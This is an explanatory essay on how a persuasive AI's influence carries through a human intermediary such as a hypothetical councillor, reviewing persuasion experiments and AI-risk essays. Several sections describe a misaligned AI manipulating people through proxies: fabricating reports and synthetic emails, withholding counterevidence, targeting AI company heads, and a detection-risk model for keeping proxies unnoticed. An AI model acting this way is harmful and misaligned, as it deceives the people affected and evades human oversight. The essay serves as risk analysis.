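# How direct control over a persuaded person affects the influence of persuasive AI

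## What it means for an AI to act through a person

Persuasive AI changes what people believe or do by communicating with them. Today it is usually a chatbot built on a large language model. Most research on it examines a single conversation between the system and the person it tries to persuade. But an AI can also persuade one person who then influences others. How much the AI's persuasive skill affects those others depends on the intermediary and on how closely the AI controls what that person says and does.

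Suppose a nine-member town council has voted six to three against leasing public land to a developer, and an AI system has the goal of reversing the vote. Over several weeks of conversation, it persuades one of the six, which leaves the count at five to four against. The AI has no seat on the council, so the councillor it persuaded must now persuade a colleague. She is the intermediary, a person whom an AI has persuaded or is assisting and who then acts on other people. The five colleagues who still oppose the lease are the targets, the people whose belief or behaviour the AI seeks to change. The town clerk, a local reporter, the councillor's husband and the voters are third parties, who can observe what she does or question it, for example by asking why she changed her mind.

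An AI can benefit from acting through a person who has powers and relationships it lacks. The councillor, for example, has a vote, a place at the meeting and colleagues who have known her for years. The online essay *levels of superpersuasion* gives the example of a mother who can get her child to send flowers on Mother's Day when a chatbot cannot. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a hypothetical AI that advances a "portfolio of human proxies".

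### Two steps

The AI first has to get the councillor to do as it says. She may not do so even if she thinks the lease is a good idea. She may refuse to risk goodwill on it, or soften the AI's argument because she has to work with these people next year.

The councillor then has to persuade a colleague, and her obedience to the AI does not guarantee that she will succeed at that either. She may be a poor speaker, or her colleagues may notice that her emails have begun to read like a consultant's report. But she may also know things the AI does not, such as that the chair of the finance committee hates being lobbied in public. Acting through a person can therefore make the AI more persuasive as well as less.

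If the vote stays at five to four, a researcher cannot tell from the result alone why the plan failed. The councillor may have ignored good advice, or she may have followed it faithfully and it didn't work coming from her. To distinguish these cases, the researcher has to record what the AI suggested, what the councillor did and how the targets responded.

### From dictated words to a weekly conversation

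Direct control is at one end of the range. The AI determines each word or action and the person carries it out, as when the councillor wears an earpiece and repeats what she hears. (Researchers call a person who speaks a program's words aloud in real time an echoborg.) The AI has a little less control when it drafts her emails and speeches and she edits them. It has less still when she makes her own plan, such as approaching the finance chair before the meeting, and the AI comments on it. It has the least control when she asks it for advice once a week and decides everything else herself.

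The difference matters in practice when something unexpected happens, such as a colleague asking about flood risk on the site. If the councillor is wearing an earpiece, the AI can compose an answer for her on the spot. A draft helps only if it covers flooding, and if she last spoke to the AI on Sunday, she has to come up with her own answer.

Drafts also affect the person who edits them. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people interact with language models, cites earlier work in which opinionated writing assistance shifted both the views users expressed in their text and their attitudes afterwards. A councillor who spends an evening polishing the AI's letter in favour of the lease may become more convinced herself, in which case the draft influences both her and her colleagues.

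*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this range experimentally. It drew on Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) levels of automation, a continuum from full human control to full machine autonomy. Its 243 participants played a three-person bargaining game with three kinds of help, all from the same underlying model. An advisor proposes an action, which the player can accept or revise. A coach waits for the player's own plan and comments on it. A delegate acts for the player, who can read its reasons but cannot veto or change the move.

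The councillor with the earpiece can stop in the middle of a sentence, but a delegate with access to her email account could write to all five opponents while she slept. A delegate can't take her place at the meeting, though, so for much of what the AI needs, direct control still depends on her consent.

When people ask how much an AI "controls" someone, they often conflate three things that are better kept separate: how often the person is in contact with the AI, how much of its advice she follows, and whether it has authority to act without her approval.

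Frequency of contact is the easiest thing to count, but the count must cover the right kind of contact. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 43% of the 121 participants used chatbots several times a day for any purpose, but only 10 (8%) asked for advice on personal decisions that often. Forty-five percent asked for such advice at least a few times a week, and 12% never did.

Uptake is the share of the AI's suggestions that the person follows, and it is rarely all or nothing. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 employees in South Korea divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed each of them either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and let them revise. Eighty-one percent revised. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and they made about half of the change it proposed. The researchers also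 placed every final portfolio on a line from the conservative recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1) and compared the two groups' averages. The averages differed by about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. A short written rationale made no detectable difference. The study tested a single piece of advice from 2024 models, with no conversation around it, so the 37% may not hold in other settings. The tendency to follow advice partway seems more likely to hold, and a councillor might well treat a draft speech the same way.

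People don't always use an AI that has authority to act for them. Zhu and colleagues let players choose on every turn whether to use the help they were offered. They found that 72.0% of players with the advisor used it for at least one proposal, compared with 61.7% with the coach and 64.6% with the delegate.

These quantities can vary independently. A councillor may chat with the AI every hour and ignore most of what it tells her, or consult it once a month and do exactly as it says. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised chatbots, treats contact and uptake as separate variables. It reports that one experimental condition still had a significant effect on advice uptake after adjustment for how often participants used chatbots in general. Suggestions also differ in importance. A single piece of advice in a month, about which colleague to approach and when to call the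 vote, may have more effect than an hour of dictated speech.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers usually measure persuasion with an attitude scale, which people fill in before and after a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a policy on three items from 0 to 100 and averaged the ratings. Software then randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about a neutral subject. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three items again.

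Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the conversation and not from who chose to have it. The control group chats about an unrelated subject. Scores can drift when people answer the same question twice, and the change in the control group's scores measures that drift. The persuasive effect is the change in the persuaded group minus the change in the control group, in percentage points.

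Leaving out a control group can make an AI seem much more influential than it is. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships reported following its advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about their hobbies. The advice conversations account for only the difference of about 16 percentage points, and even that is self-reported.

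A hypothetical study shows how the measures can be used together. A council vote can't be repeated a hundred times, so a researcher recruits 500 people to stand in for the councillor's colleagues, randomly assigns 100 to each of five conversations, and asks how strongly they support the lease.

| Conversation | Before | After | Change | Effect relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control conversation | 40 | 42 | +2 | n/a |
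| Councillor without AI | 40 | 46 | +6 | +4 |
| Councillor with occasional advice | 40 | 48 | +8 | +6 |
| Councillor speaking the AI's words | 40 | 52 | +12 | +10 |
| AI talking to the target itself | 40 | 54 | +14 | +12 |

The AI's advantage over the unaided councillor is 12 − 4 = 8 points. When she speaks its words, she gains 10 − 4 = 6 points, or three quarters of that advantage. With occasional advice, she gains 6 − 4 = 2 points, or a quarter of it.

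Researchers express the uncertainty in these figures with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(20²/100 + 20²/100), or about 2.8 points, and the interval extends 1.96 times that, about 5.5 points, on either side of the estimate. The interval for the effect of dictated speech is then 4.5 to 15.5 points, which excludes zero. The interval for the gain from occasional advice is −3.5 to 7.5 points, which is compatible with a benefit, no effect or some harm. With 1,000 people per group, the interval for the same 2-point gain would be 0.2 to 3.8 points. Detecting small gains from occasional advice therefore takes large studies, and a study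 that finds "no significant effect" of advice may have been too small to detect one.

The calculation also treats every conversation as independent. If one gifted councillor held all 100 conversations, the study would mostly measure her skill. Hackenburg and colleagues account for this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each persuader and each listener their own average.

The effect of AI advice is also harder to interpret when people are free to ignore it. Suppose only half the councillors in the advice group consulted the AI. The 2-point gain would then be the effect of offering advice. If the offer alone did nothing for the rest, the effect among those who used the AI would be about 4 points. Zhu and colleagues make the same kind of correction, dividing by the share of players who used the AI, but they caution that the result mixes the effect of a player's own use with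 benefits from other players' use.

Even an accurately measured change in attitude may not change a vote. If colleagues vote yes only when their support is above 50, a ten-point increase changes the vote of someone who starts at 45 but not of someone who starts at 20. People can also find advice convincing without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot's advice as much more convincing than the human advice. Yet average donations were £25.8 after talking to the chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

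That result may not apply to an AI with a goal of its own, because nobody had instructed the chatbot to push for a larger or smaller gift. Asked on its own, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.7, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.9, and the researchers conclude that it had accommodated the user's point of view. But the study does show that a high rating for convincingness is poor evidence that the councillor will act.

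### Which evidence bears on which step

Experiments in which an AI talks directly to the target provide the evidence for the bottom row of the table. Those that also include human persuaders provide it for the unaided councillor's row. Because these experiments have no intermediary, they don't measure the councillor's compliance or her delivery. Advice experiments such as those of Choi and colleagues measure whether a person acts on an AI's advice, but they end before that person tries to influence anyone else.

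In studies of relayed speech, a person agrees in advance to say a machine's words. Compliance is therefore almost guaranteed, and the studies can test how listeners respond to the words when a person speaks them. Games allow a clean comparison between advising someone and acting for them, though the outcome is usually a payoff rather than a changed belief. Field studies of workers who receive AI suggestions cover both the advice and its delivery to real customers, but the workers are doing a job and have not been persuaded of a cause. Detection research covers people, such as the clerk and the reporter, who might notice that something is off. Recorded cases of people acting on a chatbot's direction can establish that such compliance happens outside the laboratory, but not how often, because people who ignored the chatbot leave no record.

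The rows of the table are therefore hard to fill from any one study, and the bottom row is not a forecast for the rows above it. Hackenburg and colleagues matched strangers with strangers, and they warn that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. The councillor is such a persuader, and if her colleagues trust her enough, her unaided effect might be 14 points instead of 4, which is more than the AI achieves by itself. The AI would then have no advantage to preserve, and the question would be whether its help adds anything to what she could do alone.

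## Arguments about how much skill survives an intermediary

In the hypothetical council study, the AI kept three quarters of its advantage when the councillor spoke its words and a quarter when it only advised her. These fractions were assumed without data. Much of the debate about the real fractions has taken place in essays and comment threads on AI risk forums, and it relies more on history and analogy than on measurement.

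### Many proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power would not have to control any one person very well. It could help many ambitious people at once and then put more effort into those who make progress. Some humans have taken over countries, so an AI could in principle help a human do the same. The author thinks a superintelligent AI would probably find faster routes to power, and offers this one as a lower bound.

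Using more proxies raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but only up to a point. If each proxy has a 1% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But 100 would-be leaders in one country face the same courts, police and economy, so they would tend to fail together and the true figure would be lower.

Choosing among proxies also changes what the AI has to be good at. An AI that backs twenty councillors doesn't need to teach any of them to speak well, because it can wait to see who wins votes and help that one. In a comment on the essay, a reader imagines a likeable AI of no great intelligence to which several talented people become attached. They do the difficult work, perhaps without the AI asking, and the AI mainly gives them something to coordinate around. In that scenario, hardly any of the AI's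 own persuasive skill reaches the targets. But the reader adds that the young professionals whose skills would be most useful seem surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to an AI.

The essay grew out of an argument with a friend who thought society would resist. In his view there is "mostly an efficient market for power", meaning rivals already compete for any easy way to gain it. People also adapt to new tricks, and even to strange events they can't explain. Unlike a computer, which an attacker can take over almost instantly, a society reacts during the attack.

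The author replies by pointing to Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte. One could object that such men still had to work within a political economy, but the author answers that they had enough power to order whatever weapons and infrastructure they wanted. One could also object that they were lucky. The author grants that luck played a part and that most people with such ambitions fail, but notes that Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans years before carrying them out. An AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, or help cause one.

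These examples show that societies don't always push back in time. They are weaker evidence about intermediaries, because a dictator like Lenin uses his own judgement and voice and doesn't have to pass his decisions through someone who half agrees with him. A closer comparison is a royal favourite such as Rasputin, whom the essay with the Mother's Day example discusses. He gained great influence over the Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son. His case gives some support to both sides, since he influenced a state through its rulers, but other people at court noticed and murdered him.

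Proxies also have their own aims and may use their position to pursue them, which economists call a principal-agent problem. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that AI surveillance would make this problem easier for future dictators to manage. Surveillance could also help an AI watch its proxies, but a proxy who rises high enough can hire other advisers and may stop needing the AI.

### The narrow channel

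The Mother's Day essay also argues more generally against very strong persuasion. However intelligent an AI is, it can work only with the information it receives and the actions open to it. The essay claims that a chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. An AI allowed only 500 words might similarly fail to persuade a mediocre human to do something terrible.

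Chess players can test the first half of this argument because they have long evened up games by giving odds, which means removing some of the stronger player's pieces. A queen is usually counted as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so each side starts with 39.

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, played Stockfish 14, a program far stronger than the world champion. He estimates his own rating at about 1100, while a master's is roughly 2200. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, about half when it played without two bishops, and about 2% when it played without a rook. In the games where Stockfish had no queen, he tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. Each exchange left Stockfish with fewer ways to set traps and made his extra queen a bigger advantage.

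By those results, the essay was too cautious, since a handicap of less than a quarter of Stockfish's material was enough to change the outcome. But Stockfish had not trained for the handicap. Programmers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela, to play with pieces missing, and these are much harder to beat. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the engine gave up its queen and its opponents gave up only a knight. The contest included more than 400 games at the slower of its time limits (three minutes a side plus a second per move), most of them played by international masters and grandmasters. Only one of these players, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead of the engine, by 20 to 14.

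Leela can give away even more against weaker players. A post in the chess forum thread *LeelaPieceOdds* estimates that people rated below 1500 may need odds of a queen and two rooks to win, depending on the time limit. That is 19 of the 39 points, just under half. So the essay's claim holds, but only narrowly, and a handicap weakens an engine much less if the engine has practised with it. An AI trained to advise people might likewise get more out of a weekly conversation than one trained only to argue with targets directly.

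The value of extra material also depends on the opponent's skill. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, reckons that an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to an international master and perhaps fifty to an average eight-year-old. The knight helps the child less because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. More time also helps the opponent, and the Leela Chess Zero project expects its engine's results to get noticeably worse with every minute added to the clock. A councillor's colleague has similar advantages over a persuader, since he can sleep on a proposal or ask a friend about it, but these protect him only if he uses them.

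Persuasion itself shows some sign of the same limit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which humans could match AI persuaders once researchers artificially constrained the AI.

However, playing chess without a queen is a poor model of persuading through an intermediary. When an AI acts through the councillor, the situation is more like a game in which no pieces are missing but a weaker player makes most of the moves. The councillor can also persuade in ways the AI can't. Much ordinary persuasion involves giving people something they want, and she can offer a colleague her vote on his road scheme. A colleague who wonders whether he is dealing with a machine will correctly conclude that he is talking to a person he knows. The main limit on communication is now between the AI and the councillor. If the AI advises her only occasionally, it has only the information she remembers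 to give it.

titotal adds that real conflicts, unlike chess, involve secret information and betrayal, which favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, the imbalance of resources can be far greater than a queen if people discover a hostile AI early.

### The trusted adviser

In both the chess analogy and the story of the friend, the AI is an opponent. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people should imagine an adviser who has been right so often that ignoring him would be foolish, instead of imagining a salesman, whom they know to distrust.

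The essay assumes AIs that outperform humans at every remote-work task and describes one that wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime adviser is undermining him. Over a month, the politician's chief of staff mentions that the adviser has often been absent. A think-tank report fabricated by the AI presents the adviser's foreign policy advice as consistently bad. Constituents' emails, some real and some synthetic, demand action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI shows him the weakest arguments it can find. He also remembers the last time he overruled the AI, on an infrastructure bill, after which his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

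The AI in this story gives a lot of good advice, without dictating anyone's words, and needs one false claim to be accepted along with it. It may not have to lie much, since it can do much of its persuading by highlighting some evidence and omitting the rest. According to the essay, the AI could convince most people of something slightly crazy, such as the adviser's treachery, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

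If the argument is right, occasional advice can be enough to get an intermediary to act. It applies less to what the intermediary has to do next. The politician can dismiss his adviser without persuading anybody, but the councillor still has to win over a colleague. An AI that doesn't want its persuasive skill lost when someone else makes its case therefore has a reason to seek out people with formal authority. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* similarly names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets.

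A commenter on the trusted-adviser essay replied that governments already deal with unreliable technical advisers, who exaggerate the threats from their own field and let their politics influence their recommendations. These advisers have a good deal of influence, but they are not irresistible, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause problems of about the same size, unless events become so hard to follow that decision-makers have to defer to the AI on almost everything. Even then, the commenter thought the trouble would come from the AI's competence rather than from unusual persuasiveness.

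The author answered that an AI would be more like an adviser and an executive assistant combined. A human expert writes one memo among many, and the minister can phone someone who disagrees. The AI might also summarise the other memos, and could be doing the same for every other minister.

The commenter's comparison seems right for an AI that is one voice among several, and nothing in the essay shows that today's chatbots are more than that. The disagreement depends on whether the decision-maker still has a source of information that the AI has not shaped. Rival AIs might provide one, but the essay gives reasons to doubt this, since they could collude or be unable to spot each other's lies. It also predicts that people who distrust their AI will work more slowly and lose out to people who don't.

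*Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was OpenAI's best-known language model, reaches a more moderate view by examining why persuasion is usually so weak. Political canvassing has very little effect, and the propaganda studies it cites mostly found changes of one or two percentage points in vote share. It offers an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so a short conversation with someone we don't trust should rarely change anything important. Friends and spouses probably have much more influence, but a campaign can't supply one for every voter because personal time is scarce.

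An AI can supply that time directly, as a companion or assistant. The essay also points out that the AI doesn't have to change anyone's mind permanently, as long as people trust it above their other sources and come back before the effect wears off. An assistant could earn that trust by being right about things its users can check, so that they also believe it about things they can't. The author gave a 30% chance to such an assistant and a 15% chance to a more powerful persuader that wins trust even from people warned against it. Both estimates were for systems feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and the author called them "very made-up numbers".

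An intermediary offers another way round the shortage of time. The councillor has already spent years with her colleagues, so the evolutionary defence against strangers does little to protect them from her. In the early days of large language models, forum writers imagined a tool for this situation and called it a coach. It never talks to the target. The user gives it her past conversations with him and whatever else she knows about him, and it tells her how to persuade him. (In Zhu and colleagues' terms, it is closer to an advisor, because it proposes what to say.) A model that is dull to talk to might still predict his reactions well enough to help. If a coach made her requests 30% more likely to succeed, a request that used to work one time in five would work about one time in four.

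### A simple model

A small model makes it easier to see where these arguments differ. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose the councillor's campaign consists of many equally important decisions, such as whom to approach and what to say first. Deciding everything alone, she would achieve an effect of h. The AI would achieve a if it made every decision. If a share f of the decisions follows the AI, the result is

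(1 − f)h + fa = h + f(a − h).

With h = 10, a = 20 and f = 0.3, that comes to 13. The AI's full advantage is 10 points and 3 of them survive, so f is the share that survives. This share is contact multiplied by uptake. If the AI advises on half of the decisions and she takes its advice 60% of the time, f is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

The result depends heavily on the councillor's own skill. If she would score 18 alone, the same advice from an AI that scores 20 raises her only to 18.6. If she would score 25 alone, it lowers her to 23.5. This also makes it attractive for the AI to choose among proxies. To get a score of 18 from a councillor who would score 10 alone, it has to make 80% of her decisions, but it can get the same score without intervening if it chooses a councillor who would score 18 alone.

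The assumption that all decisions matter equally is the easiest to doubt. Suppose there are ten decisions, and the timing of the vote counts for half of the outcome while the other nine share the rest equally. If the AI decides only the timing, the result is 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. If it makes three of the minor decisions instead, the result is about 11.7. One suggestion is then worth more than three, provided the AI knows when its advice matters most. Chess experiments have measured how much such well-timed advice is worth.

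The formula also assumes that the councillor delivers the AI's choices as well as the AI would. If she reads its arguments woodenly and they achieve 8 instead of 20, the result is 10 + 0.3 × (8 − 10) = 9.4, which is below the 10 she would have achieved without the AI. If her colleagues trust her, the arguments could instead achieve more than 20. Decisions also depend on one another. A clever opening question is no use if she can't handle the answer, so carrying out 30% of a brilliant plan may bring much less than 30% of its benefit.

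Each assisted act also risks exposing the arrangement. If that risk is 2% per act, independent of the other acts, the chance that n acts all go unnoticed is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 acts and 13% for 100. The table combines this with the first formula for a campaign of 100 decisions. It assumes that discovery removes everything the AI added but leaves the councillor with her own 10 points.

| Decisions that follow the AI | Effect if nobody notices | Chance nobody notices | Average gain from the AI |
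|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 82% | 0.8 |
| 30 | 13 | 55% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 15 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 13% | 1.3 |

Under these assumptions, complete control is worth less on average than control of half the decisions. If the risk per act were lower, or the public didn't much mind, complete control would be worth more again. The same arithmetic applies to a portfolio of proxies. If twenty proxies each perform 10 assisted acts, about sixteen should escape notice, but the chance that all twenty do is below 2%. That matters if people who catch one proxy go looking for the others, as the friend who believed in a reactive society would predict.

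The least safe assumption here is that the risk of detection for each act is independent of the others, and it can make the overall risk look too low or too high. If colleagues grow suspicious, so that the risk is 2% for the first act, 4% for the second and so on, the chance of getting through 10 acts falls from 82% to 31%. But if there is a 2% chance that somebody is watching closely enough to catch the first act, and otherwise nobody is watching, each act taken alone still carries a 2% risk, yet 100 acts go unnoticed 98% of the time. Similarly, the politician in the trusted-adviser essay has six sources that confirm the AI's claim, but all of them trace back to the AI, so consulting a seventh that does the same would not make him any more likely to discover the lie.

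## Experiments in which the AI talks to the target itself

Hackenburg and colleagues have made the most thorough measurements of how much an AI and an unaided person can each influence a target. They tested AI persuaders against several groups of skilled and well-paid humans in four experiments, which ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets. They preregistered all four, filing their plans publicly before collecting any data.

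### Amateurs, debaters and canvassers

In the three experiments on attitudes, each target discussed one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. The text conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told the targets whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade mainly by providing information.

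The first group of human persuaders was 132 ordinary online workers. The second came from a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth, and 87 of them took part in the main experiment. The third group was 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten questions themselves, picking those they expected to argue best. The fourth group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The best performer in each group except the first won £1,000.

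| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | The questions a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Relative to a control conversation, the AI's effect was about 12.9 points. An elite debater's effect was almost two thirds as large, and an ordinary worker's was a little over a third as large.

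Even the best human persuaders don't appear to have beaten the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 persuaders in the first two experiments, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points. Their method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, because a very high score from a handful of conversations is usually partly luck. Without this adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16.

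These figures can replace the invented ones in the simple model of the councillor's campaign. An ordinary worker would have to follow the AI in about 44% of decisions (3.6/8.2) to match an unaided debater. A debater who followed it half the time would gain only 2.3 points. The experiments don't test whether persuasion increases in proportion to the share of decisions in which the person follows the AI, as the model assumes.

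### Why older comparisons found no lead

A year earlier, by contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations. But the individual results varied a lot, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average combined systems of very different ability.

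Some of the older studies found that AI had an advantage. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants held short debates with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs that weren't tied. Others found rough equality. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), the open model Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. But independent raters picked the winners, and a debater can impress raters without changing the opponent's mind.

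Newer models probably explain part of the change, but the instructions given to them matter too. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the target's moral values. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. The 2026 experiments on attitudes used the same fact-heavy strategy throughout. Studies in which the model was simply told to argue a case would therefore have underestimated how persuasive it could be.

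### Coaching before the conversation

In their second experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let the debaters learn from the AI. Forty-three of the 56 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions it had been following. They could also reread their own earlier conversations, marked with how far each had moved the target. This was the first feedback they had received on how persuasive they were. At any point in a transcript, the tool could show them what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they argued the same ten questions again for the same prizes.

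All of this help came before the new conversations. While debaters talked to their targets, the AI made no suggestions and the software blocked copying and pasting. The test therefore resembles a councillor consulting the AI the day before she meets her colleague. It doesn't measure what the AI could add by prompting her during the meeting.

The coached debaters wrote about 10 more words per message (19%) and made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation (54%), which implies a rise from roughly 3 claims to 4.6. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

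An interval of that width implies a standard error of about 0.77 points, so the gain was only 1.3 standard errors above zero. If coaching had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still appear about one time in five. The researchers therefore call the gain not significant, but this doesn't show that coaching was useless. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point would require a standard error of about 0.36, which would take between four and five times as much data.

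The study also had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so the 1.0-point gain may include the effect of another round of practice. The 13 who didn't come back may also have differed from those who did.

The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Without their gain, the gap would have been 5.1 points, so the best estimate is that coaching closed about a fifth of it. The data are compatible with anything from a slight widening of the gap to closing somewhat under half of it. The estimate is still useful because the AI helped only in advance and the humans did all the talking. However, the debaters were already experts, and beginners might have had more to learn from the tool or might have been less able to use it.

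### Slowing the AI down

The same experiment included an AI restricted to roughly the message length and speed of the human debaters. The researchers aimed to hold it to 51 words and 92 seconds per message. In the first experiment, the AI had averaged 294 words per message and started replying in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day. When a share p of the planned conversations was complete and the messages in them averaged M words, the researchers requested messages of (51 − pM)/(1 − p) words from then on. For example, if messages in the first quarter of the conversations averaged 63 words, the next request would be for 47. In the end, the messages averaged about 55 words.

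With this handicap, the AI did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI at full speed beat the slowed one by 4.2 points, so its whole lead over the best human group seems to have depended on how much it could write and how fast. Even so, the slowed AI tied with champion debaters who had done about 16 hours of research and 25 practice conversations.

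An AI that works through a person has something like this handicap when the person has to speak its words. The AI can draft a 294-word email for the councillor to send to a colleague and lose little influence. But if it prompts her through an earpiece, she has to say those words aloud, which takes about two minutes at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. Few colleagues would listen to several speeches of that length in one conversation.

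But speech is also much faster than typing. The debaters typed 54 words in 95 seconds, including time to read and think, or about 34 words a minute. In that time, a person repeating dictated words could say almost 240. The experiment therefore limited the AI more than speech would, and an AI dictating through an earpiece might keep some of the lead that the slowed AI lost.

### Facts per conversation

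The researchers think speed matters because it lets the AI fit more facts into a conversation. They used software to extract every fact-checkable claim from the persuaders' messages. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89).

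The effect grew with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount and the thirtieth claim adds much less than the third. On a logarithmic scale, going from 3 claims to 4.6 covers only about 17% of the distance from 3 to 37. The expected gain is therefore 17% of the 5.1-point gap, or 0.9 points, which fits well with the 1.0 points the debaters gained from coaching. On this account, they learned the AI's method but could carry out only a small part of it at human speed.

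The R² of 0.89 is based on a small number of group averages, and the groups that made more claims also wrote longer messages, so it doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. People may take a long and immediate reply as a sign of expertise, whatever it contains. The comparison with the slowed AI is randomised, but it changes length, delay and claims all at once. Targets rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower than the full-speed AI on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, as would be expected if the claims caused the persuasion. They also rated it 6 or 7 points lower on enjoyment and on feeling understood. A better test would fix the length and timing of messages and vary only the number of facts in them.

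The slowed AI also fits the explanation poorly in one respect. It made about 12 claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made 4.6. On the logarithmic scale, that difference should have made the AI nearly 2 points more persuasive, but the two tied. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their regression, humans did 1.4 points better than their number of claims predicted, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. If that difference is real, people persuade slightly more with each fact than an AI does, and an intermediary with plenty of the AI's facts could be more persuasive than her pace suggests.

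Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found that the number of claims predicted persuasion, though less closely. It explained 44% of the variation across all their conditions and 75% among models that commercial developers had trained. They assigned the strategies at random, which shows that the instruction to use facts caused the greater persuasion. But the instruction may also have changed the tone or structure of the messages, so the facts themselves may not have been the cause.

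Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who argues that if facts are what persuade people, that is good news for human reasonableness. This is partly right, but people also need to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which targets in the 2026 experiments couldn't reliably do.

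In the *Science* experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, even as the model became more persuasive. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped, since a model told to make facts up in another condition made more false claims without persuading people any better. The errors look more like a side effect of producing so many claims. They are a particular danger for an intermediary like the councillor, who repeats the claims under her own name. A colleague who finds that one of her figures is false may stop trusting her on everything else.

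### One message or a conversation

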